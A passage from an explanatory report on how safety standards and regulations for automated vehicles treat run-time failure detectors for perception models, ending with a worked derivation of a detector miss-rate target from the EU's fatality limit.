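Engineers have to reduce both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can deal with known scenarios by improving the model or restricting where the vehicle drives. They have to search for the unknown ones, which earlier texts call "unknown unsafe", using simulation, road tests and monitoring after sale. Discovering a scenario moves it into the known group but doesn't by itself make it safe. Waymo knew by the end of April 2026 that closed freeway lanes were a hazard, and its cars were still entering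 them in November.

A failure detector is one of the few measures that can act on an unknown hazardous scenario the first time it happens. ISO 21448 allows for such run-time measures but does not require a detector for wrong labels. It also leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, who must justify them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers how engineers derive safety requirements for an AI component, choose and check its training data, test it, and monitor its performance in use. Possible safeguards include monitors and redundant components. The specification sets no minimum AUPR, FPR95 or recall. A manufacturer could use it to justify a segmentation model with a detector, or one without a detector if other evidence were strong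 enough.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. A company might claim that its car will not hit debris on a motorway, argue that a detector catches the obstacles the car's main model misses, and offer test results as evidence. An assessor could object that the tests contained only 31 distinct obstacles, or that they used a hand-drawn road outline. UL 4600 also has companies define indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in use, that a claim was wrong. For a detector, one indicator could be the number of obstacles per million kilometres that the lidar found and the detector missed, with the company choosing the limit.

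All three are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

### What the regulations require

UN Regulation No. 157 comes closest to requiring failure detection at run time. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must check itself continuously for failures and confirm that it is performing properly. The regulation gives the example of checking that the sensors have detected an object at or beyond their declared range since the car started. For driving at up to 60 km/h, that range must be at least 46 metres ahead. The system must also detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the range, such as bad weather.

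These checks could catch a blinded camera or thick fog but would miss the person labelled as a pole, because the network can give the wrong label even when the camera has a clear view to 46 metres. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over, and it normally begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded after ten seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time, so this procedure is too slow for a box in the lane, for which the regulation relies on emergency braking.

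The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on broader rules for automated driving systems, including those without a driver. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, track and road tests, and reporting from vehicles in use. This approach resembles that of UL 4600 and leaves the choice of detector to the manufacturer.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving systems and relies largely on recalls and investigations. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) sent NHTSA recommendations that, The Nation Thailand reports, included evaluating developers' safety assessments once these become mandatory. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US vehicle-safety official warned companies in July about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles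 interfering with emergency crews. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to finalise competency standards for autonomous vehicles before the current presidential term ends.

### From a vehicle target to a detector target

The European Union does give a number, though for the whole vehicle. Its Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles offers an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. Engineers could derive a target for a detector from it. If r is how often the main model mislabels a dangerous obstacle in the vehicle's path, q is the chance that an undetected mistake kills someone, and B is the share of the limit that the engineers assign to this hazard, the detector's miss rate m must satisfy

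m ≤ B / (r · q).

Suppose the model makes such a mistake once in 10,000 hours, and one undetected mistake in 100 is fatal. Without a detector, this hazard alone would cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the limit for the whole vehicle. If the engineers allot a tenth of that limit to this hazard, B is 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and the detector may miss at most 1% of the mistakes. This assumes that every correct alarm prevents the collision and that false alarms cause no deaths.

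The 1% figure is only as reliable as the values of r and q, which the crash records and recall filings don't give. Engineers would also have to measure the miss rate only on obstacles that the main model has already mislabelled, which are probably harder than average for a detector too. All of the 300 or so distinct obstacles needed to show a miss rate below 1% would have to be of that kind.
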